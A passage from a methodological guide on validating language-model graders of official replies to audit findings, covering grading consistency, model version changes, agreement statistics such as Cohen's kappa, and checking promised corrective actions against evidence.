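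The upgrade pass alone raised macro-F1 for all three models tested, by 0.07 to 0.15, although the smallest gain could be chance. Adding the downgrade pass helped GLM-4.7 slightly but hurt the other two, taking DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.63 back down to 0.55. Kawada also chose the 0.95 threshold using the same 308 answers, which probably inflates the scores slightly. An oversight body should test each pass separately on the model it plans to use, and drop any pass that does not help.

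In more than half of its remaining errors, GLM-4.7 had accepted an ambivalent answer as a clear reply, a mistake no respondent will report. Kawada's upgrade rule could easily make such mistakes more common with official replies, because it ignores everything after the first substantive sentence. For example, a department could write, "The Department agrees with this recommendation. It will consider publication when funding allows." For official replies, an upgrade pass should look for the requested commitment anywhere in the text, and a downgrade pass should look for a later sentence that takes it back.

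#### Finding the doubtful grades

A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to which grades need rechecking. In Kawada's test, 81% of the labels at or above the confidence threshold were right, compared with 76% of those below it, so nearly one in five of the labels that were not rechecked was wrong.

Running the grader several times on the same reply can also show which grades are unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models repeatedly choose the better of two texts on 29 tasks, and about 14% of the verdicts changed from run to run. The changes were concentrated in a few tasks. Many verdicts never changed, while each model's verdicts on eight tasks changed more than 20% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable model on one set of conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Newer models may be steadier, but if changes are similarly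 concentrated for official replies, three runs would identify a fairly short list of unstable grades. The software can recheck a reply when its *grade* changes between runs, and ignore changes of type that don't affect the grade.

Much of this variation comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark student essays and found that temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the model. Setting it to zero makes grades more repeatable, but a borderline reply may then get the same wrong grade every time, without the variation between runs that would have flagged it.

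A model can give the same grade repeatedly and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a model's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. Sunkavalli got very stable scores by averaging three for each essay. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best model's averages were further from the human marks than two trained markers were from each other.

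### Using more than one model

Models differ in how strict they are, as Ma and colleagues found while building the training data for EvasionBench. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash independently labeled executives' answers and disagreed on 3,645 of them, about 16%. Those two models and GPT-5.2 then settled each disagreement by majority vote between the two labels.

On the same disputed answers, Opus chose "direct" 53% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57% of the time, and Gemini chose "fully evasive" 24% of the time, more often than the others. If one county graded its replies with Opus and another used GPT-5.2, the first would look more forthcoming on close cases even if their replies were identical.

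Ma and colleagues trained Eva-4B on labels chosen by a three-model vote. A copy trained on Opus's labels instead scored 80.6 on macro-F1, 4.3 points lower than Eva-4B. A third copy, trained only on answers where the first two models had agreed, scored 81.4, so Opus's verdicts on the disputed answers seem to have slightly lowered the score. This is evidence that voting makes better training data, but Ma and colleagues did not measure how well the vote itself matched human labels, which an oversight body would need to know.

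The judges also apparently favoured whichever label they saw second. In a test on 5,541 answers, they chose Opus's label 63.5% of the time when it always came first and 68.6% when the order was random. Software that has a model choose between two candidate grades should therefore shuffle them, or run both orders and recheck any reply for which the choice changes. The order in which the instructions list the grades might have a similar effect, which an oversight body could test by reversing the list on a sample.

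#### What voting cannot fix

A majority vote corrects a mistake only if most of the models don't make it. In a third of Eva-4B's errors, most of the top models made the same mistake, so a vote among them would have repeated it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled. If k models make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

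n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With no correlation, nine models are worth nine votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. By the same formula three models are worth 1.7 votes, and no number of additional models with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same ability would almost always have been right when they agreed. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

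The single model has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because Kohli could identify it only after checking every model against the human labels. A panel gives an oversight body without such labels some protection against picking a poor model. If the body does have labels, it would probably do better to use them to choose a single good model.

Choosing a more varied panel helps only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and using different model families, prompt styles or training runs did not remove the shared errors. Models that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. A second opinion should therefore come from a different model, but agreement between the two is still only modest evidence.

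A second model is probably most useful for finding doubtful grades. Any reply that the two models grade differently should be added to the list for rechecking, but agreement between them should not be taken as confirmation that a grade is correct.

### Step 5: saving the version and testing the next one

Developers replace their models within months, and a new version can grade the same text very differently. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The share of papers that Claude Opus would accept fell by 52 percentage points between versions 4.6 and 5.5, on a random sample of 183 papers. The share that Gemini would accept fell by 53 points between an earlier and a later version, on 60 papers.

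These changes were much too large to be random variation between runs. In a smaller sample of 22 papers that both Opus versions reviewed, 15 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Running either version a second time changed the verdict on just one paper. Guo also told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, but a 79-point gap between them remained.

This was partly because the newer version found more faults, listing a median of 27 weaknesses per paper against the older version's 12. A third model checked a sample against the papers and rated more than 80% of both versions' criticisms as supported. A newer grader might similarly find more gaps in official replies, most of them real. A chart of grades over time would then make the county look more evasive from the month the grader was updated, even if its replies had not changed.

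A newer version of a model can grade more harshly or more leniently than the older one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity differed in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Three newer models were harsher and two were more lenient.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, which need different remedies, and recommend testing a new version on a fixed set of items before relying on it.

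| What the new version changes | How it shows on the fixed set | Zhang and Yang's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How strict it is | Scores rise or fall, but the items stay in roughly the same order | Adjust the new scores |
| Which items it prefers | Items swap places by more than they do when the same version runs twice | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
| Whether it can tell items apart | Most items get the same score | Do not use it |

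The last kind is easy to miss. A new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote sensible reasons specific to each one. A reviewer who read a few of those reasons would have noticed nothing wrong. The fixed set exposes the problem at once, and Zhang and Yang estimate that the whole check takes about 200 calls to the model.

They treat one score covering more than half of the items as a warning sign of this failure. That test would produce false alarms on official replies, because most replies in a well-run county may really be responsive. The fixed set should therefore contain similar numbers of replies at each level.

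The rescored sample should also be large enough to detect the smallest change that matters. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably, but the smallest needed about 100. With only three grades, there is little room to adjust the scores afterwards. If the new version has moved half of the middle-grade replies down to "evasive", no formula can identify which ones to move back. Regrading all the replies is simpler, and most oversight bodies have few enough to afford it.

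All of this depends on knowing which version of the model produced a grade. A hosted model's name may refer to different versions at different times, so the software should request and record a dated version where one exists, as the KCLarity team did. The developer can still withdraw that version. One of Sunkavalli's twelve models became unavailable after marking the Portuguese essays but before marking the English ones. An oversight body that wants to use the same grader for several years could download an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, though it may be less accurate.

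The prompt needs the same care as the model version. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, the models' order from harshest to most lenient barely changed on the Portuguese essays but changed considerably on the English ones. Zhang and Yang found that rewording the prompt partly restored Mistral-Small's ability to tell proposals apart. Even a small edit to the instructions therefore creates a new grader, so a jury that changes the prompt or the model should regrade the previous year's replies before comparing them with this year's.

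## Measuring agreement with human reviewers

A grader can quote its evidence and give the same grade every time, yet still be wrong about most of the vague replies. To check its accuracy, an oversight body must have people grade a sample of the same replies and compare their grades, called *reference labels*, with the grader's. Nobody has published reference labels for replies to audit findings, so the body will have to make its own. Careless labelling can make a grader look much better or worse than it is.

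### Making the reference labels

At least two reviewers, and preferably three, should grade each reply separately, using the same written scale as the grader. They should not see the grader's output or each other's grades.

Having reviewers correct the grader's answers may be quicker than having them grade unaided, but it can inflate the grader's measured accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to decide which themes applied to quotations from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, which they were free to ignore, and others saw no suggestions. Those who saw suggestions accepted so many that the overall mix of labels changed significantly. The models appeared more accurate when scored against these assisted labels than against the unassisted ones.

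The suggestions didn't save time. On one set of quotations, workers took about 54 seconds each without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though they spent some of the extra time rating how useful the suggestions were. The workers with suggestions felt more confident. Trained auditors may be harder to sway than online workers, but hiding the model's grade from them has no downside.

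The body should also keep two sets of labelled replies, one for improving the grader's instructions and one that must stay untouched until the final test. Otherwise the instructions will gradually come to fit the particular replies in the test, and the score will be too high.

The body needs to record reviewers' disagreements before anyone discusses them. In February 2025 the Office for National Statistics, the UK's official statistics agency, published a review of 37 coroners' reports on suicides by children. One researcher coded the coroners' concerns by theme, and another then repeated the work independently. They agreed on 66% of the codes before discussion and 99% after it. For the remaining 1%, they kept the lead researcher's choice.

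Because the agency published both figures, readers can see how hard this coding was. The 99% alone would have made it look almost mechanical. Discussion can improve a label, for instance when one reviewer points out a date that the other overlooked. But a reviewer may also give in without being convinced, which leaves a doubtful label that looks as certain as the rest. An oversight body should therefore keep each reviewer's original grade, the agreed grade and the reason for any change.

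The reviewers' original grades show how well a model can reasonably be expected to do. If two reviewers agree on 80% of replies before they discuss them, a model that agrees with each of them on 80% is doing about as well as another reviewer would. Someone who had only the labels the reviewers settled on afterward might think the same model had failed because it got one reply in five wrong.

### Calculating Cohen's kappa

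Two reviewers who graded replies at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. Suppose one reviewer gives the three levels to shares a₁, a₂ and a₃ of the replies, and the other gives them to shares b₁, b₂ and b₃. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would agree on a share

pₑ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃

If they actually agree on a share pₒ, they have beaten chance by pₒ − pₑ. The most they could have beaten it by is 1 − pₑ, and kappa is the ratio of the two:

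κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the human check on EvasionBench by Ma and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on 89 of the 100 answers. The answers were spread evenly over the three levels, so chance agreement was 3 × (1/3)², or one third. Kappa was therefore (0.89 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.835.

Official replies are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Suppose 80% of a county's replies are responsive, 15% are at the middle level and 5% are evasive, and two reviewers again agree on 89%. Chance agreement is now 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665, because both reviewers would often choose "responsive" by chance. Kappa falls to (0.89 − 0.665) / 0.335, or about 0.67.

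Researchers often describe a kappa above 0.80 as "almost perfect" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". By that convention, the county's reviewers would have done worse than those who labelled EvasionBench, although both pairs agreed on 89% of items. Comparing kappas is therefore risky unless the mix of grades is similar. An oversight body should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements so that readers can calculate any measure they want.

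Raw agreement alone would be a worse measure, however. In the same county, a grader that called every reply responsive would agree with the reviewers 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

A single kappa also averages over easy and hard distinctions, and agreement on CLARITY varied greatly depending on which two categories were compared. If the oversight body plans to publish a list of evasive replies, it should separately measure agreement on the distinction between the middle level and "evasive".

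### Ordered grades and uncertainty

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. On an ordered scale, confusing "responsive" with "evasive" is worse than confusing either with the middle level. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a penalty and compares the average penalty with what chance would produce:

κ_w = 1 − (observed average penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The most common version, quadratic weighting, penalizes disagreements in proportion to the square of the distance between the grades. On a three-level scale, the penalty is 1/4 for a disagreement between neighbouring levels and 1 for a disagreement between the extremes.

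Ten of the 11 disagreements on EvasionBench involved the middle level, so the average penalty was (10 × 1/4 + 1) / 100 = 0.035. If the levels were evenly spread, the average penalty expected by chance would be 1/3. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.035 / 0.333, or about 0.90. If all 11 disagreements had been between the extremes, ordinary kappa would still have been 0.835, but weighted kappa would have fallen to 0.67.

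Weighted agreement statistics suit responsiveness because its levels have an order. They don't suit the respondent's position, since "refuses" isn't halfway between "accepts" and "undecided". Quadratic weighting also penalises disagreements between neighbouring levels only lightly, yet the difference between the middle level and "evasive" may determine whether an oversight body accuses somebody.

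Any kappa from a sample is uncertain. For ordinary kappa, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, where, for n replies,

standard error = √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n] / (1 − pₑ)

For the 100 EvasionBench answers, the interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. For 100 replies with the county's uneven mix, it is about 0.49 to 0.85, which covers anything from mediocre to excellent agreement. Halving the width takes four times as many replies.

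The formula assumes that the replies are independent, but twenty replies in one letter probably share an author and a style. A safer method is the *bootstrap*. Software draws whole letters at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many letters as the original sample had, then recalculates kappa. It repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results give the interval.

If only 5% of replies are evasive, a random sample of 100 will contain about five, far too few to measure the grader's sensitivity (the share of evasive replies it flags). The usual solution is to include more of the replies the grader flagged. This works, but it can easily mislead, as a test on coroners' reports shows.

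### The PFD Toolkit study

Osian and colleagues built the PFD Toolkit, open-source software that uses a language model to search and classify coroners' Prevention of Future Deaths reports. They used it to try to reproduce the official review of child suicides. GPT-4.1 read all 4,249 reports published from July 2013 to November 2023 and flagged those in which the coroner attributed the death to suicide and the person was 18 or younger. When a report gave no age, the model could infer it from clues such as a school year. The whole analysis took just over eight minutes.

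The software flagged 72 reports, against 37 in the official review. Ten of the 72 dated from before 2015, when the official review began, so the fair comparison is 62 against 37. Most of the gap probably arose because the Office for National Statistics relied on category tags on the judiciary's website to find its reports. It acknowledged that it would have missed reports without the right tags. About 70% of reports have no tag, according to earlier research that Osian and colleagues cite.

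To check whether the software's higher count was also more accurate, three clinicians reviewed a sample of 144 reports, including all 72 that the software had flagged and 72 that it had not. They worked independently and could not see the software's answers. The even split was meant to stop them from guessing how many child suicides to expect. They had a written rule to decide unclear deaths on the balance of probabilities.

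Before discussion, agreement among the clinicians had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.766. They then resolved their differences at a meeting. The software's labels matched the resolved labels on 91% of the reports, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82.

Osian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.98 for that kappa. The formula above gives a narrower interval, 0.73 to 0.91. Their interval matches a different formula, which is meant for testing whether agreement is better than chance.

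#### What the balanced sample conceals

The software and the clinicians agreed on 91% of the 144 reports and disagreed on 13. Osian and colleagues do not say how many of the 13 were false flags and how many were child suicides that the software had missed. Both kinds of error count equally in the sample but not in the full collection, because the clinicians checked every flagged report but only 72 of the 4,177 unflagged ones. If those 72 were a random draw, each miss among them would represent about 58 misses in the full collection.

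The table shows three ways the 13 disagreements could have arisen, assuming a random draw. Kappa in the sample is 0.82 in all three.

| False flags | Misses | Child suicides found, in the sample | Child suicides found, in all 4,249 reports | Kappa for all 4,249 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 12 | 1 | 98% | 51% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 26% | 0.39 |

A single miss would mean the software had probably found only about half of the child suicides. Even with no misses, a random sample of 72 could not rule out an error rate of about 4% among the unflagged reports, or about 170 missed cases.

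These figures may not apply, because the sample was probably not random. Osian and colleagues call it "stratified, decoy-boosted" but do not explain how they chose the 72 unflagged reports. "Decoy" suggests that they picked reports resembling child suicides, such as those on young adults. That would have made the test harder and more likely to expose misses, but nobody could then work out how many reports each miss represented. The official review's list of 37 reports would have provided another check, since any that the software had not flagged would be a likely miss, but the Office for National Statistics did not publish the list.

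An oversight body can avoid this problem by sampling the unflagged replies at random and recording the share it sampled. It can also include extra borderline replies if it samples them separately and records that share too. It will need both shares if it corrects its totals for the grader's errors.

The toolkit's task was also easier than judging replies. A coroner's report usually makes clear how someone died and roughly how old they were. To judge a reply, a reader has to compare it with a recommendation and decide whether a vague sentence amounts to an answer. The toolkit also sorted the coroners' concerns into 23 themes, which required more judgement, but the clinicians checked only whether each report concerned a child suicide. The official researchers had initially agreed on just 66% of codes when sorting concerns.

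### Testing compliance judgements against legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests a task that is closer to grading replies. It compares models with legal experts at judging whether a company's technical documents comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to show that the systems meet certain rules. As with a reply to a finding, the author of such a document wants to be judged favourably, and the reader has to decide whether the text meets a written requirement.

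Very few real documents of this kind are public, so Marino and colleagues had a model write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. Each excerpt was written as evidence that a system complied with one article of the Act, such as the one on record keeping or human oversight. The researchers instructed the model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to include a particular violation in each of the others. Six people, all law students, law graduates or lawyers, graded the excerpts on a scale from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people grading each excerpt.

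The experts' agreement was 0.651 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, another measure that corrects for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of reviewers, even if they graded different items. Much of the disagreement came from two of the experts, one of whom tended to score about 0.9 points low and the other about 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in because dropping reviewers after seeing the results would have made the agreement look better than it was.

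They then compared ten models with the median of the three experts' scores. The table gives results for six of them.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the experts' median, in points | Average size of the error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
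| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 0.658 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Gemini's agreement with the experts (0.863) can't be compared directly with the experts' agreement with each other (0.651), because the two figures are different statistics. The experts' median score is also easier to match than any one expert's score, because it removes much of the effect of an unusually harsh or lenient reviewer. A fair comparison would take each expert in turn and measure how well that expert and the model each matched the other two.

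Several models scored the excerpts too high. o3 mini scored 54.2% of them above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. GPT-4o put the excerpts in nearly the right order, with the second-highest rank correlation of the ten models, but its scores were almost half a point too high on average. It would have looked like one of the best models by rank correlation alone. If a model graded official replies this way, evasive ones would move up to the middle level, but the ranking of departments would hardly change.

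Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its generosity but made it worse on the other three measures. An oversight body with a lenient grader should therefore first find out which replies the grader overrates. If most are promises without dates, a rule about dates will probably help more than an instruction to be strict.

The excerpts may also have been easier to judge than real documents. The experts generally found them plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but the model that wrote them had been told what violation to include, whereas a department's lawyer would try to remove any sign of one. On the other hand, the models were at a disadvantage because only the experts could look things up.

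### When more than one grade is defensible

The experts disagreed most over a credit-scoring system's risk management, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, the same as if all three had been sure that the system complied. Comparison with the median would count a model's score of 1 as badly wrong, even though one of the experts gave the same score.

Sometimes a reviewer can see a case for two grades. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests handle this badly because they force people to choose one. For example, ten reviewers might all think that "middle" and "evasive" are both reasonable grades for the Sheriff's promise to study "options for public reporting" within six months. If they had to choose one, eight might pick "middle" and two "evasive". A grader that also considers both reasonable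 but picks "evasive" would then agree with only two of the ten, even though it differs from the other eight just in how it breaks the tie.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each reviewer to mark every grade they would accept, called a *response set*. For each grade, software calculates the share of reviewers who accept it and the share of the grader's repeated runs that do. It squares the differences between these shares, adds them up for each reply, and averages the results over all replies. A lower average means closer agreement. In the Sheriff's case, the ten reviewers and the grader would all mark both grades, so the difference would be zero.

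They compared the two approaches with eight models on 11 rating tasks. On one task, spotting toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh when people had to choose a single answer. With response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude was 30% worse at making the same decisions as people.

However, Guerdan and colleagues simulated people's response sets in these experiments, because the existing datasets contained only single answers. They assumed various probabilities that someone who had given one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiments show that single-answer tests can pick the wrong model if people often accept more than one answer, but not how often people do.

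The simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues recommend is a rule for ties. An oversight body could tell both the reviewers and the grader, "If 'middle' and 'evasive' both seem reasonable, choose 'middle'." This gives respondents the benefit of the doubt and makes single grades comparable again. If no rule seems fair, the body can collect response sets. If it already has many single grades, it needs response sets for only a small share of the items. In the experiments, 100 items with both a single grade and a response set were enough to choose a model almost as well as with response sets for every item.

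If the oversight body has only single grades, the fallback is to compare the spread of the reviewers' grades with the spread of the model's grades over several runs, without first reducing the reviewers' grades to a majority grade. This comparison is less reliable when reviewers often see two reasonable answers.

Response sets take reviewers more effort and make a careless reviewer harder to detect, because someone who accepts all three grades for every reply can never be wrong. The body should therefore ask for a reason whenever a reviewer marks more than one grade.

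### Deciding whether the grader can replace a reviewer

Even a carefully calculated kappa doesn't show whether a grader is good enough, because there is no natural passing score. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the grader with human reviewers. At least three reviewers label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The test then sets one reviewer aside and checks whether the model or that reviewer agrees better with the others.

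Suppose reviewers A, B and C grade a reply as "responsive", "middle" and "middle", and the grader says "middle". With A set aside, the grader matches both of the others and A matches neither, so the grader does better on this reply. With B set aside, both B and the grader match C but not A, so they tie. For each reviewer, the test calculates two shares over all the replies:

- the share on which the grader did at least as well as the reviewer
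- the share on which the reviewer did at least as well as the grader

The grader beats a reviewer if its share is significantly higher than the reviewer's share minus ε, an allowance for the higher cost of human reviewers. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers after a correction for running several tests at once.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for online workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The allowance is largest for experts because their time is the most expensive. That suits a researcher on a budget, but an oversight body that intends to criticise departments by name should be wary of accepting a grader noticeably worse than its own auditors. It could set ε at 0.1 or lower, but it would then need more replies. In most of the datasets, an allowance of 0.1 required about twice as many items as one of 0.2.

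Requiring the same people to grade every reply is a problem for a grand jury, whose members are more likely to divide the work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each reply still needs at least three human grades, but they can come from different people. The software calculates Krippendorff's alpha from three human grades per reply, then replaces one of the three with the language model's grade and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the replies to test whether any drop in agreement is small enough to accept.

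By default, the grader may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human reviewers have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the grader may add up to 0.04. The grader passes if alpha with the grader included stays above 0.56 in at least 95% of the resamples.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt that told them to reason step by step, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Results depended heavily on the task. All 11 models tested on restaurant reviews passed, but on a dataset called Loneliness, where people's alpha was 0.90, adding even the best model's labels reduced it to 0.61. Models can evidently fail on a task even when people agree closely on it, so a good result on earnings calls can't replace a test on official replies.

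One dataset, of small photographs, also had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test passed the right models. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

About 100 items were often enough. At five minutes a reply, three reviewers would need 25 hours in total to grade 100 replies, which most oversight bodies could manage. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the models that were better than people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. But those simulations used four possible labels and six reviewers per item, and tasks with fewer of either need more items. A body with three grades and three reviewers should probably plan for 150 to 200 replies.

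The test is meaningless if the reviewers hardly agree, because the permitted drop grows with their disagreement. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when people's alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. That is a very low threshold for grades that might embarrass a department, and a body whose reviewers barely met it would do better to rewrite its grading scale.

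A pass also means only that the grader is about as good as a typical member of the group that supplied the labels, who may be a volunteer with an hour's training. Such a test cannot detect a mistake that the reviewers and the grader share. If all of the reviewers made the Tuolumne jurors' mistake of demanding a timeframe in a reply to a finding, and the grader's instructions contained the same mistake, they would agree perfectly. The body should therefore ask someone who knows the law and did not help write the scale to check some of the replies on which everybody agreed.

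## Checking promised action against evidence

Even a grader that agrees closely with careful reviewers has read only the reply, not evidence of what the institution did. In March 2016 the US Department of Energy accepted all three recommendations in its Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Audit Resolution and Followup Process* (2016), and the inspector general called its planned actions responsive. One recommendation asked for clearer guidance on how officials should check that corrective actions had worked. The inspector general had asked for much the same thing in 2010. The Department had a draft by that December but still had not issued the new rules more than five years later. A grader could have correctly given the 2016 reply top marks, but that grade would not have shown whether the Department would do what it promised.

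A reply can falsely report that work is finished, as Tuolumne's did about its insurance report. Even when the work is finished, the problem can remain.

### Recommendations closed too early

The Energy Department tracks audit recommendations in a database and closes them when managers certify that the work is finished. To test those certifications, the inspector general chose four audit reports from 48 that the Department had closed between October 2010 and September 2014. In three of the four, the work was incomplete or had not solved the problem:

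- **Heating and cooling.** A 2009 audit had found that the Department was wasting energy by heating and cooling empty buildings. Auditors went back to 29 buildings at two sites in Tennessee that could turn their systems down outside working hours. Only 11 were doing so.
- **Staff on loan.** A 2007 audit had asked for guidance on laboratory contractors' employees who work temporarily for other federal agencies. Officials closed the recommendation after the Department issued a letter about staff assignments, but the letter specifically excluded this kind. Two laboratories ran up almost $6 million in excessive costs in a single year.
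- **Legal settlements.** After a 2009 audit of contractors' legal costs, the Department published a new regulation and closed the recommendation. A later audit of 46 settlements found no documented review of whether the Department should have paid for 36 of them, worth more than $62 million.

Anyone who closely read the letter about staff assignments could have seen that it did not apply. Auditors could find the other two problems only by looking at the buildings and the settlement files.

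The fourth report, on Energy Star labels, had led to effective action. In a similar check in 2010, the inspector general had found that the work done in response to four out of five reports was unfinished or ineffective. According to the 2016 report, the Department also closed 88% of the 48 reports later than its one-year target.

A larger and newer review found far fewer failures. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2024), TIGTA re-examined 20 of the 270 corrective actions that IRS technology staff had closed in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. The IRS had fully carried out 19. Sixteen of those had worked, one had not, and TIGTA could not test the other two because the systems were changing.

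The IRS had not carried out its commitment to fix security vulnerabilities on time. It closed this action in November 2020 based on an updated procedure and a desk guide. TIGTA looked at scans from May to September 2023 and found that 14 of 23 items had gone unfixed beyond the 60-day limit. The published report redacts the details of these items. The office that approved the closure explained that its reviews focus on policies and procedures.

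The action that did not work concerned outdated software. The IRS had promised a process for documenting the risk of each outdated program it kept using, and it created one. But in March 2024, 939 outdated programs were running on its network, and the IRS could produce the risk documents for only three of them.

TIGTA's two failures in 20 aren't directly comparable with the Energy Department's three in four, because the Energy Department's inspector general counted a whole report as a failure if any of its recommendations had been closed wrongly. If a report had five recommendations and each had an independent 10% chance of failure, 41% of such reports would contain at least one failure. Both offices also chose their cases by judgement, so neither result gives a failure rate for closed recommendations in general. TIGTA picked higher-risk actions, and two of the Energy Department's three failures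 were the subject of separate follow-up audits, so the inspector general may already have suspected trouble.

### What counts as evidence

In these cases, officials often accepted a document showing an intention when they needed a record of the result. The table gives examples from the IRS, a county follow-up in Marin, California, and the invented jail.

| Promised action | Shows an intention or a decision | Shows the action |
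|---|---|---|
| Fix security vulnerabilities on time | A written procedure | Several months of scans |
| Have the chief information officer approve large purchases | An order giving the officer that authority | Ten purchase plans with the right signatures |
| Encrypt taxpayer files sent to debt collectors | A feasibility study | Samples of the encrypted files |
| Commission a study of the District Attorney's office | Approval to spend $500,000 | A signed contract and the finished study |
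| Publish monthly jail occupancy figures | A policy requiring publication | The figures for every month since June |

Sometimes the promised action is itself to produce a document. If a jury recommends that a city adopt a policy, the adopted policy and the minutes of the vote are enough to show that the city did so.

The timing of the check also matters. Energy Department officials told the inspector general that they could not both meet the one-year target and test whether an action had worked, because an action needs time to take effect before it can be properly tested. The Department responded with a new directive that "eliminates the one-year timeline", according to ExchangeMonitor's *IG Says DOE Not Effectively Completing Audit Report Corrective Actions* (2016). An oversight body could instead keep the deadline and check twice, once when the respondent says it has finished and again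 a year or so later.

The later check would also catch actions that lapse. A check in the first few months would have recorded a success in Mono County, California, where police, the sheriff, mental health staff and the hospital had agreed to improve communication and train together. According to the county Civil Grand Jury's *Compliance and Continuity Final Report*, they began but stopped because of staff shortages.

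### Promises and later action in Marin County

Most grand jury follow-ups count what respondents wrote. The Marin County Civil Grand Jury found that respondents said they had implemented the recommendation or would do so in 54% of replies to the 2021–22 reports, promised further study in 32% and refused in 14%. In Contra Costa County this year, 17 of 45 recommendations "have been implemented", eight will be, one needs further analysis and 19 will not be implemented, according to CC News' *Contra Costa County Grand Jury Releases 6 Reports* (2026). The Contra Costa jury's figures come from its review of the responses, so the agencies themselves are claiming that those 17 recommendations were implemented.

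In December 2023, the Marin County Civil Grand Jury's *To Implement, or Not to Implement, That Is the Question* (2023) set out the replies to 47 recommendations. Four months later, the grand jury's *What Have They Done?* (2024) compared the replies to six of the eight reports with what had happened since. The jurors interviewed agency heads and managers, read budgets, minutes and internal records, and asked some interviewees for supporting documents.

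| Recommendation | Reply in 2023 | Position by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| District Attorney to report quarterly on the backlog of criminal cases | Will be implemented | No report; the office and the county could not agree on its contents |
| District Attorney to hire two or more experienced former prosecutors | Implemented | One hired |
| City of Novato to design and begin a plan to end its deficit | Will be implemented | New financial controls, but no plan |
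| County to plan and budget for a round-the-clock mental health crisis team | Will be implemented | Team working round the clock before the deadline |
| Novato to begin planning a sales tax increase | Needs further analysis | Increase planned for the November 2024 ballot |

The answer "will be implemented" was followed by full success, partial success and failure in different cases, while a request for more analysis led to a definite proposal. Most of the accepted recommendations produced some action, and the jurors classed only one, the District Attorney's quarterly report, as not implemented at all.

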